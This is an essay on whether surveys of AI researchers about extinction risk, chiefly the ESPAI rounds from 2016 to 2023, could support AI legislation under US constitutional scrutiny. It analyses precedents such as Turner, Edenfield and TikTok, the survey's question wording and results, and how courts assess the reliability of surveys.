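# Surveys of AI researchers on extinction risk as evidence for lawmakers and courts

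## What a court asks when a law rests on a predicted catastrophe

Since 2016, a group led by Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish AI research how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something as bad. The median answer in these surveys, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has been 5% or 10%. A legislature may cite that figure to justify restricting AI developers, and a company challenging the restriction in court is likely to dispute it.

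Suppose a state forbids developers to release their most powerful models until they have tested them for dangerous abilities and published the results. The statute's findings cite a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction. A developer sues in federal court, arguing that the law violates the United States Constitution. The judge will decide whether the legislature was entitled to act on the risk, not whether AI will cause human extinction. The evidence the state needs depends largely on which constitutional test applies.

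### Legislative and adjudicative facts

An adjudicative fact concerns the parties to a case, such as who did what, when, and with what intent. In the developer's lawsuit, the abilities of its model and the cost of the required tests are adjudicative facts. A legislative fact is a general fact about the world on which a law or legal rule rests. The chance that AI causes extinction and the opinions of AI researchers as a group are both legislative facts.

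The difference matters because Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a court accept a fact without proof ("judicial notice") if nobody could reasonably dispute it, governs only adjudicative facts. The committee that drafted the rule explained that judges could not think properly about what the law ought to be if they could rely only on indisputable facts. Its example was *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept the old rule that one spouse could not testify against the other, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That factual claim is disputable, but the committee thought it would be intolerable to bar the Court from considering it.

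Rule 201 therefore does not let the developer exclude the survey by showing that experts dispute the 5%, or let the state have the 5% treated as settled. The judge may read the survey and its critics even if neither side submits them. The committee also left room for ordinary evidence, citing a 1934 case in which the Supreme Court sent a dispute over New York's milk controls back to the lower court to hear evidence on the economics of the milk trade. A judge reviewing an AI statute could also hear evidence, including cross-examination of the people who ran the survey.

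### Three levels of scrutiny

Most economic regulation faces only rational-basis review, in which the court asks whether a legislature could rationally have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose. The challenger carries the burden, the state need not produce any evidence, and the court may uphold the law for a reason the legislature never gave. Under intermediate scrutiny, by contrast, a court may not replace the state's stated interests with other suppositions, as the Supreme Court explained in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). The survey hardly matters under rational-basis review. A legislature that cited a single essay warning of catastrophe, or nothing at all, would very likely win, and proof that the survey's methods were badly flawed would not change the result.

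Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content. Under the test the Supreme Court restated in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), such a law must advance important governmental interests unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government has to justify the law with evidence.

Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech because of what it communicates. Courts presume these laws unconstitutional, and the government must prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A forecast that experts dispute is weak support for such a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended its limits on selling violent video games to minors as a predictive judgment based on competing psychological studies, and the Supreme Court held that ambiguous proof was not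 enough. A law about future harm can still survive strict scrutiny. In the TikTok litigation, the federal appeals court in Washington assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the statute.

A developer can challenge an AI statute on First Amendment grounds by arguing either that the law regulates expression directly, for example by dictating what a model may output or what a company must publish, or that it regulates conduct but disproportionately burdens people engaged in expression. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that it has no clear framework for claims of disproportionate burden and assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

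If the developer fails at this step, the state probably wins with or without the survey. If the court applies strict scrutiny, the state needs much more than a survey. The survey is most useful under intermediate scrutiny.

### The *Turner* test

The leading authority on laws that rest on forecasts concerns cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that operators would otherwise drop many of them and that the dropped stations would deteriorate or fail. The cable industry sued. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court found the law content-neutral, chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back for more evidence. After 18 months of further fact-finding, the case returned to the Court, which upheld the law by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997).

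In its 1997 *Turner* opinion, the Court held that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictive judgments. Their only task is to make sure that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence." Courts apply the "substantial evidence" requirement more leniently to Congress than to an administrative agency, and it does not matter whether Congress was right. The evidence in *Turner* was mixed. In the years without carriage rules, only 31 stations had gone off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, while some 263 new ones had started up. But the growth rate had fallen from 4.5% in 1986 to 1.7% by 1992, stations were failing more often, and Congress could reasonably expect the decline to continue. The Court added that Congress need not wait for the entire harm to occur before acting.

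A state defending a law meant to prevent extinction will rely heavily on that last point, since a legislature that had to wait for the harm could never act. The developer will answer that the forecast in *Turner* extended a visible trend. By the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year. There are no earlier human extinctions to extrapolate from, so a forecast of one has to be inferred from what current models can do, how they behave in tests, and what the people who build them expect.

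The Supreme Court also used evidence that Congress never saw. It first reviewed the material before Congress, including three years of hearings and a survey of broadcast stations sponsored by the Federal Communications Commission. It then considered expert declarations and internal industry documents that the parties had gathered on remand, and found that these confirmed Congress had acted reasonably. A state that cited the 2022 ESPAI survey can therefore offer the 2023 and 2024 surveys as corroboration. But the test still refers to the record before Congress, so a state that legislated on an empty record and looked for evidence only after a developer sued would need a court to go further than *Turner* did. Both sides can submit later evidence, and the cable companies added their own studies on remand.

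Only parts of the Supreme Court's 1997 opinion in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* had a majority, so page numbers matter when quoting it. A majority joined the test, at pages 195 and 211. Four Justices joined most of the review of whether cable operators would really drop stations, at pages 196 to 207, and Justice Breyer joined that review except where it relied on an anticompetitive rationale. It includes a statement useful to a state, that Congress may rely on evidence from interested parties. Justice O'Connor, dissenting for four Justices, accepted that courts owe deference to congressional predictions but insisted that they keep an independent duty to inquire. Her dissent contains the best arguments for a developer's lawyer challenging a thin record.

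### Harms that are real

In *Edenfield*, Florida's Board of Accountancy had prohibited accountants from approaching potential clients in person or by telephone without an invitation. Scott Fane, an accountant who had built a practice in New Jersey by soliciting clients this way, sued. The Board said the ban prevented fraud and kept auditors independent. The Supreme Court agreed that these interests were substantial but, with one Justice dissenting, struck down the ban as it applied to business clients. A government that restricts commercial speech must show that the harms it recites are real and that the restriction will alleviate them to a material degree, and "mere speculation or conjecture" does not meet that burden.

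The Board offered no studies or anecdotes, from Florida or anywhere else, although 21 states placed no specific restrictions on the practice and could have supplied examples of any trouble. Its evidence was an affidavit from Louis Dooner, a former chairman, who believed that an accountant who solicits clients needs the business and may bend the rules to keep it. The Court called the affidavit a series of conclusory statements.

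A developer will say that a survey of AI researchers has the same flaw as the Dooner affidavit on a larger scale, because it collects many conclusions without the reasons for them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Dooner had helped to run the body he was defending and the researchers have no such stake in the statute. But the objection has force, because respondents who enter a percentage on a survey form don't explain how they reached it, and a court cannot check their reasoning.

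*Edenfield* and *Turner* are more consistent than their results suggest. In *Turner*, the Court also asked whether the law addressed a real harm and would materially relieve it. The main difference is how much the Court defers to a legislature that has offered some evidence, and the Florida Board in *Edenfield* had offered almost none.

### The two decisions of 2025

In *TikTok*, the harm had not yet happened. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video platform's American operation or have it effectively shut down, because China might use the company to obtain data on 170 million American users. The companies did not seriously dispute how much data the platform collected, but they argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. A developer would attack an extinction survey in much the same way, by conceding that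 the harm is possible but denying that it is probable.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument without estimating any probability. It cited the deference in *Turner* and observed that lawmakers must often forecast events without complete empirical support. It relied on Chinese law, which lets the government require companies to surrender data, and on a record of China's years-long efforts to collect data on Americans. The Court found it reasonable to infer that China might use TikTok in the same way, and said the companies had given no basis for concluding otherwise.

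This is the most helpful precedent a state has, but it is easy to read too much into it. The Court also gave weight to the government's judgment on national security and foreign policy, which a state legislature regulating AI cannot easily claim. It decided the case a week after argument, called its holding inherently narrow, and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The record also contained much more than opinion. Justice Gorsuch, who doubted that the law was content-neutral, agreed with the result because years of government study had produced compelling reason for concern.

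In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law under which some sites that carry sexual material must check that their visitors are adults. The Court held that intermediate scrutiny applied because the law burdens adults' protected speech only incidentally, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) compares this with a 2004 decision, in which the Court applied a more stringent test to a federal law meant to protect minors online and found it probably unconstitutional. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because the Texas law burdens speech based on its content (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification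 for pornography sites*).

The Justices in *Paxton* divided over which test to apply. Texas was responding to something that minors could already see online, so the case offers little guidance on how to prove a future harm. A state defending an AI law could cite it as an example of a state statute that burdened protected speech but did not face strict scrutiny. Even that use is open to argument, because EFF, a digital-rights group that condemned the ruling, reads it as covering only age checks for certain sexual material.

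### Whether states receive the same deference

*Turner* and *TikTok* both concerned acts of Congress, so the Court did not have to decide in either case how much deference courts owe a state legislature. It is safest to assume the question remains open.

The Supreme Court gave two reasons in *Turner* for deferring to Congress. The first was that a legislature is better equipped than a court to gather and weigh large amounts of data. This applies to state legislatures too, though less strongly to one that sits a few months a year with a small staff. The second was respect for Congress's authority to make predictions "when enacting nationwide regulatory policy". This reason doesn't apply to states, because they don't enact nationwide policy.

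The Supreme Court has given local governments latitude in choosing their *methods*. In a case about a city's rules on amplified sound, it said that a regulation's validity does not depend on whether a judge agrees with the decision-maker. But the Court showed Florida no visible deference on whether the harm existed in *Edenfield*, or in *Ibanez v. Florida Dept. of Bus. & Prof. Reg.* (1994), where it repeated the rule against conjecture. Both of those cases involved licensing regulators, and a state could argue that an elected legislature deserves more deference. That argument remains available after *Brown*, because the Court rejected California's reliance on *Turner* on the ground that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny, not on the ground that California was a state. A state's lawyers would do well to ask for *Turner* deference and to build a record that could survive without it.

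### Proving concern and proving size

A state might offer a survey of researchers to prove either that informed people take the risk of extinction seriously or that the risk has a given size, such as 5%. These two claims need very different support.

When the state wants to show that researchers are concerned, their survey answers are the fact it needs to prove. If the median answer is 5%, at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and that is true whether or not their estimates are right. The developer can still argue that respondents differ from the researchers who did not respond, or that they understood the question differently from the way the statute presents it. Both objections are serious, but evidence about the survey can address them.

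If the state cites a survey to prove how large the risk is, the answers are only testimony about the future. The state also needs to establish that AI researchers can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Adding respondents does not establish this, because if researchers cannot forecast extinction, ten thousand of them are no better a guide than ten.

The case for a restriction depends heavily on whether the researchers' estimates are accurate. A legislator who multiplies a 5% chance of extinction by a world population of eight billion gets 400 million expected deaths, and almost any restriction seems minor by comparison. If the true chance is 0.05%, the same calculation gives 4 million. If the researchers' answers bear no relation to the true chance, the legislator learns nothing from the calculation. Many researchers are worried in all three cases, so their worry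 alone does not show which one applies.

Under intermediate scrutiny, researchers' concern partly supports a state's case. *TikTok* suggests that a court can accept a forecast without a number, so the state need not prove the 5% figure. Broad concern among people who know the technology also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the risk as conjecture. But Dooner's concern was not enough in *Edenfield*. Researchers' concern is a sign that there may be good reasons for it, and a court following that case will want to see those reasons.

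The size of the risk matters again when the court asks whether the law burdens too much speech. In *Turner*, the law put broadcasters on 5,880 cable channels, a number the Supreme Court could use as a rough measure of both the benefit to the stations and the burden on the cable operators. Nobody can make a comparable count for extinction. A state that defends a heavy burden by pointing to the size of the risk will have to defend its estimate. It will also need evidence that its remedy works, because researchers' answers about the chance of extinction do not show that testing models before release would lower it.

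The wording of the statute's finding therefore affects how a developer can challenge it. If the statute declares that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the developer can call experts to dispute the number. If it instead declares that at least half of the researchers who answered a survey put the chance at 5% or higher, the developer has to dispute the survey.

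## What the surveys asked and what researchers answered

A finding about researchers' answers has to match the questions they answered. The ESPAI team has asked about catastrophe in four wordings. None concerns extinction alone, and in one the team tells respondents to assume that machines will someday outperform human workers at every task.

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, most recently in 2024, when 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues took part. On 31 October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They have since appeared in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Anyone building a record now should take the 2024 figures from that release and cite them first, rather than relying on the subtitle. But they should not repeat its claim that the 2024 round was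 the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, because 2,778 people had answered the 2023 survey.

The 2023 round is still the largest in the series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) describes the methods and results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail.

### How the surveys ran

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so AI Impacts and its collaborators built their invitation lists largely from conference papers. They did not pick respondents by reputation.

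| Round | Dates | Authors invited | Researchers contacted | Answered | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | A reward of unstated size |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half) | About 4,271 | 738 | None mentioned |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | $50 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, which surveyed only researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 round used the same conferences but contacted only half of their authors, because another research group was surveying the other half. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The wider pool makes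 comparisons with earlier rounds less reliable, but probably only slightly. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tested the $50 payment by writing to two random groups of 1,003 researchers and offering it to only one of them. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents could take a gift card or a prepaid card, or give the money to charity. Even with the payment, the response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016.

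The survey software gave each respondent a random selection of questions rather than the whole questionnaire and, on some topics, one of several versions of the same question. This kept the median completion time to about 16 minutes and let the team test whether small changes in wording altered the answers. Because the versions were assigned at random, the people who answered any one of them should resemble the respondents as a whole. But each version had a smaller sample, so a brief that cites the 2023 survey's total of 2,778 respondents for every result will be wrong about most of them.

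The survey team took two further steps that may matter if they have to testify. They tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students before using them. They also preregistered the 2023 survey, publicly filing their plan for the questions and analysis. This makes it harder to accuse them of choosing a method after seeing which one gave the most striking result.

A legislature can rely only on evidence that existed when it acted, so the surveys' publication dates matter. The 2016 results circulated from 2017 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. AI Impacts posted the 2022 results on its website in August 2022, within days of closing the survey, and released the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. Neither set went through a journal's peer review until October 2025, when the same journal published them together. A state that relied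 on either set to pass a law before then used figures that no journal had reviewed. It can argue that the method was nearly identical to the one the journal had accepted in 2018, and it can offer the 2025 article as later corroboration under *Turner*.

### The wording of the four questions

The outcome question has appeared in every round from 2016 to 2023. It relies on a definition that respondents read first: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people would adopt.

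The question then tells respondents to "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and asks how good or bad they think its overall long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents had to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five kinds of impact. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them came impacts that were good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) use the same wording.

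The extinction questions came near the end of the survey. In 2023 each respondent who got that far received one of three versions:

- **General question**, for about half of respondents. It begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and continues, after no pause or explanation, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?"
- **Loss-of-control question**, for about a quarter. It replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and is otherwise identical to the general question.
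- **100-year question**, for about a quarter. It adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general question.

Respondents typed in a percentage. The 2016 survey had no extinction questions. The 2022 survey included the general and loss-of-control versions of the extinction question, and the 100-year version was new in 2023.

These differences affect what lawmakers can accurately claim in a statute. Answers to the outcome question are probabilities that assume HLMI arrives. A researcher who thought it might never arrive could answer 5% and still put the overall chance of catastrophe from HLMI lower. The extinction questions don't assume that HLMI arrives, and the general version covers any way AI could lead to disaster, including people deliberately using AI to cause one. Only the 100-year question has a time limit. The 2022 form did not define "disempowerment", so respondents had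 to decide what it meant.

### The 2023 answers

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the outcome question, 58% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad result at 5% or more. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave much higher numbers. The loss-of-control question had the highest median, although it covers only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster described in the general question.

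The journal article describes the figures in the last column in two ways. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the extinction questions, they write that between 41% and 51% gave "a greater than 10% chance". Many people answer such questions with exactly 10%, so the two phrases could describe quite different shares of respondents.

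A finding should say "at least 10%" rather than "more than 10%". If 51% of those who answered the loss-of-control question had given more than 10%, the median, or middle answer, would also have been more than 10%, and the article reports it as exactly 10%. The medians do not show which wording is correct for the other two extinction questions, but a chart in the appendix presents the results for all three under the label "10% or higher". The anonymised answers are public on the Open Science Framework, so either side in a lawsuit can count them.

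The appendix also contains a figure that an advocate for the law would be tempted to quote but that a state should leave out of its findings. One table reports that 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The next table gives a median of 5% for respondents who had "thought more". Unless the two tables divide the respondents differently, at least one of them is wrong, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% cannot have a median of 5%.

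### The answers since 2016

Only the outcome question allows a comparison over all three of these rounds. The table gives medians, with means in parentheses.

| Kind of impact | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% (27%) | 10% (24%) | 10% (23%) |
| On balance good | 25% (30%) | 20% (26%) | 25% (29%) |
| More or less neutral | 20% (20%) | 15% (18%) | 20% (21%) |
| On balance bad | 10% (14%) | 10% (17%) | 15% (18%) |
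| Extremely bad | 5% (9%) | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

Each respondent's five percentages add up to 100, but the medians do not, because each row has its own middle respondent.

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then returned to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Because the mean ended where it began, the series as a whole shows no decline, and 2022 may have been an unusual year or an unusual sample. A developer could still present the drop after 2022 as evidence that researchers became less worried once ChatGPT appeared late that year. The median for a very good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022 and did not recover.

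In the 2022 survey, only 149 respondents answered the general question about extinction, with a median answer of 5%, and only 162 answered the question about extinction through loss of control, with a median of 10%. The 2023 survey found the same medians with about nine times as many respondents on the general question and about four times as many on the loss-of-control question. The larger samples are the best reason to cite the 2023 survey instead of the 2022 one, even where the numbers are identical.

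The 2022 figures nevertheless got wide attention. AI Impacts lists citations of that round in *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Politico* and elsewhere, nearly all from 2023, so a witness who takes a figure from an article of that period is probably quoting the smaller 2022 survey. Only 162 of its 738 respondents answered the question about losing control of AI with catastrophic results, so it would be wrong to testify that half of the 738 gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

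### Common misreadings

The 5% figure is the probability that the median respondent gave to an outcome such as human extinction, which that respondent thought would probably not happen. The most damaging mistake is to write that 5% of AI researchers expect human extinction. This makes concern look like the view of a small fringe, when 58% of respondents to the outcome question gave a chance of 5% or more. The survey also does not support the opposite claim, that most AI researchers expect AI to destroy humanity.

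The figures cover other outcomes besides extinction, so it is a mistake to treat them as estimates of extinction alone. In the outcome question, extinction is only an example of an extremely bad result. The extinction questions cover both extinction and a world in which humans survive but have permanently lost power over their future. Grace and colleagues note that the two kinds of question got similar answers, which might suggest that most respondents who imagined an extremely bad outcome had extinction or disempowerment in mind.

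That inference does not show how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often seem more concerned about these. If a statute mentions only "human extinction," a developer can use the questionnaire to show that the survey asked about something broader. A statute could avoid this problem by using the wording respondents read, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," though it is clumsier.

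The survey software gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,637 (95%) answered the version they received, and 97% answered the outcome question. Some critics have also claimed that most respondents skipped the extinction questions. That mistake is easy to make when looking only at the 100-year version, which 655 people (24%) answered, because the software sent everyone else to another version.

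Respondents had to answer the outcome question to continue, so its high completion rate is weak evidence that they found it sensible. Hardly anyone skipped the extinction questions, which were optional. AI Impacts tested the worst case by assuming that everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question belonged to the least worried part of the sample, and the median would still be 5%. This test covers people who started the survey and stopped, but not the much larger number who never started it.

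### What else the respondents said

A legislature that quotes only the catastrophe figures could be accused of quoting selectively, because the same respondents were hopeful on balance. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. About 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

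Support for safety research was broader than agreement on the size of the risk. Of the 1,329 people who received the question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, and 8% wanted it to have lower priority. The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, and its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret as well as studying long-term existential risks. A respondent could therefore support such research without worrying about extinction or wanting any new law.

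The survey also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven more specific dangers deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. That answer may be more useful than any of the extinction figures for a statute that requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, because it concerns a particular harm that a test could look for. But it measures concern rather than probability, and Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have rated a danger highly because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

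Other answers favour a developer. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, and respondents may have had the general public in mind. A developer's lawyer could still quote the figure, which comes from the same survey the state relies on.

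The 2023 survey asked what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. This was the closest the survey came to asking about restrictions. AI Impacts reports no question on whether governments should regulate AI developers, so a state that wants to show that researchers support its law will need other evidence.

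## How courts have treated surveys offered to justify a law

A state can present the ESPAI figures to a judge through the legislative record, a brief or an expert witness. Its choice affects how easily the developer can challenge the survey.

### How a survey reaches the judge

Lawmakers put a survey in the legislative record by citing it in a statute's findings, printing it in a committee report or taking testimony from the people who ran it. The rules of evidence do not bind a legislature, so nobody has to prove that the survey is sound. Legislators may question a witness at a hearing, but a developer that opposes the law has no right to. It has to wait for the lawsuit, where it can call its own experts to criticise the evidence lawmakers relied on. Under *Turner*, showing that the survey is flawed is not enough to defeat the law if the rest of the record reasonably supports the legislature's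 conclusion.

The easiest way to put a survey before a court is to describe it in a brief, filed either by the state or by an outside group as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"). Nobody swears to a brief's contents or answers questions about them under oath, and the other side usually has to reply in writing. If the survey first appears in a brief on appeal, no trial judge will have examined it.

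Expert testimony gives the developer the most opportunity to challenge a survey. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. The developer can question the expert under oath before trial and in court, ask for the data and hire its own expert to reanalyse them. Judges usually decide challenges to statutes without a jury, and they tend to apply Rule 702 less strictly in such cases, so they are more likely to give a flawed survey little weight than to exclude it.

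The state need not call a member of the ESPAI team. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman explain in *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for federal judges, that parties often call an expert to testify about a survey somebody else ran. But that expert must know the survey's purpose, target population, sampling, questions, missing data and statistics. In 2012 a federal judge in California excluded a survey because the expert could not explain how it was administered, how its panel was selected or how its data were weighted.

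The developer could question the ESPAI team about every choice it made, but it probably could not ask any respondent how they arrived at 5%, and no expert can answer that for them. Professional standards generally forbid survey researchers to reveal who took part, and several courts have refused to order them to do so.

Respondents' absence from court also raises the problem of hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Judges once doubted that they could admit surveys, both for this reason and because surveys rely on samples. According to Diamond and colleagues, Rule 703 settled both doubts by turning attention to the validity of a survey's methods. The rule lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in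 the field reasonably rely on material of that kind.

Survey answers may also fall within Rule 803(3), the hearsay exception for statements of a person's present state of mind. The exception would cover a researcher's statement that they put the risk at 5%. But it does not cover a statement of belief offered to prove the fact believed, so the state could use the answers to show that researchers are concerned, but not that the risk is 5%.

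To prove the size of the risk, the state would need an expert who had estimated it. That expert would have to persuade the judge that people who estimate such risks reasonably rely on surveys of AI researchers. The developer would dispute this, and the state would then have to defend both the survey and the expert's estimate.

### What makes a survey reliable

The *Reference Guide* is not law, and a judge may depart from it. But it is the most likely source of a judge's questions, so a state should be able to address each of its criteria before citing a survey.

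Diamond and colleagues first compare the target population, meaning everyone whose views the survey is supposed to represent, with the list from which the survey team drew its sample. A list that leaves out part of the population is usually worse than one that is too broad, because the survey cannot show how the missing people would have answered. Their example is a survey about running shoes conducted at running events, where people probably know the brands better than ordinary buyers do. The ESPAI lists cover authors at particular conferences and journals. If a state calls the respondents "AI experts", opponents could object that the lists leave out experts who do not publish there.

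The next criterion is how the survey team chose people from the list. The ESPAI team wrote to named researchers, so its survey meets this criterion much better than a web poll that anyone can take. Open polls do not meet the standards for admission, however many people answer, because the participants select themselves. The National Geographic Society received 50,000 responses to one such survey, yet its Canadian participants differed markedly from those in a national telephone survey. A developer will reply that researchers who accept an invitation also select themselves, especially when only 15% accept.

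Diamond and colleagues set no minimum response rate. Surveys with very different rates have often produced similar results, and a survey with a high rate can still miss an important group. The rate matters less than whether the people who did not answer hold different views. The expert presenting a survey should bring evidence on that point, for example by comparing early and late responders or by weighting the answers to match known features of the population. These methods cannot reveal what the missing people think, and weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

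Federal agencies have a firmer rule. The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006) require them to plan an analysis of non-response bias if they expect a response rate below 80%, or below 70% for a single question. The standards do not bind private researchers or courts, and a response rate below the threshold does not by itself invalidate a survey. A developer can fairly ask what analysis the ESPAI team did, but cannot argue that federal standards disqualify the survey.

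A court may also reject a survey if its crucial question is ambiguous enough. Missouri's supreme court faulted one that asked members of the public whether defendants in a "compensatory damage" trial should be punished, because the term means little to non-lawyers. Unclear wording can change the results. When researchers asked people how many days a week they had butter, some respondents wondered whether margarine counted, and reported butter use dropped dramatically once the question excluded it. Researchers usually guard against this by testing questions beforehand, as the ESPAI team did with its new ones.

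People sometimes answer a question on which they have no opinion. Offering a "don't know" option commonly raises the share of people who pick it by 20% to 25%, according to Diamond and colleagues, but it can also lead people who do have a view to pick it to avoid the effort of answering. Diamond and colleagues leave the decision to offer it to the survey's designers, who should be ready to defend their choice. That choice matters a great deal for a question about human extinction, because a typed percentage looks the same whether the respondent has thought about the subject for years or for ten seconds.

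Respondents who know who is paying for a survey may adjust their answers to suit the sponsor. In *Marria v. Broaddus* (2002), a federal court in New York excluded a survey of prison administrators about a policy of intercepting certain literature. The questionnaire opened by asking for the administrators' help and telling them that their answers would be used to prepare the policy's defence. The ESPAI was not written for a lawsuit, which reduces the risk that it favours one side. But a survey written for other purposes may not cover what the court needs to know.

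The last criterion is disclosure. A good report gives the survey's sponsor, population, recruitment method, number of refusals, dates, exact questions, data treatment and limitations. The party relying on the survey should generally also hand over the raw data if it has them. The ESPAI does well here because its questions, sample sizes and anonymised answers are public.

Diamond and colleagues add that a court should judge accuracy by the precision the case requires. An election poll has to distinguish 49% from 51%, while a trademark survey may only have to distinguish 20% from 40%. A state can tolerate a good deal of error if it wants to show substantial concern among AI researchers, but not if it relies on the exact figure of 5%.

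### *Florida Bar* and the missing methods

The Supreme Court has accepted a survey with much less documentation than the ESPAI. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), it upheld a rule that stopped personal-injury lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives for 30 days after an accident. The Florida Bar said the letters invaded the privacy of grieving people and damaged the profession's reputation. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and required proof that the harms were real, as it had in *Edenfield*.

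The Bar submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study. In a survey of Florida adults, 54% said that contacting people about an accident violates their privacy. In another survey, of people who had received lawyers' letters in 1987, 45% thought that such letters were designed to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people", 26% considered them an invasion of privacy, and 27% thought less of lawyers and the courts as a result. The summary also quoted angry complaints, including one from a man who received a law firm's letter shortly after an accident that injured him and killed his fiancée.

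The summary did not include the surveys themselves, and it gave few details of how many people had answered or how the consultants had chosen them. Five Justices accepted it anyway. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Court's earlier cases did not require data to come with "a surfeit of background information", and that the Court had even let governments defend restrictions on speech with studies of other places. She also stressed that the challengers had offered nothing to refute the Bar's evidence except a bare assertion that the rule lacked a factual basis.

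Justice Kennedy, who had written the *Edenfield* opinion two years earlier, dissented for four Justices. The majority had called the Bar's anecdotal evidence noteworthy for its breadth and detail, but Kennedy called the summary "noteworthy for its incompetence". He objected that one of the parties had prepared it and that it included no explanation of methods or discussion of excluded results. On his most generous reading, 34 pages dealt with letters to potential clients, and only two of those summarised a study of what Floridians thought of such letters.

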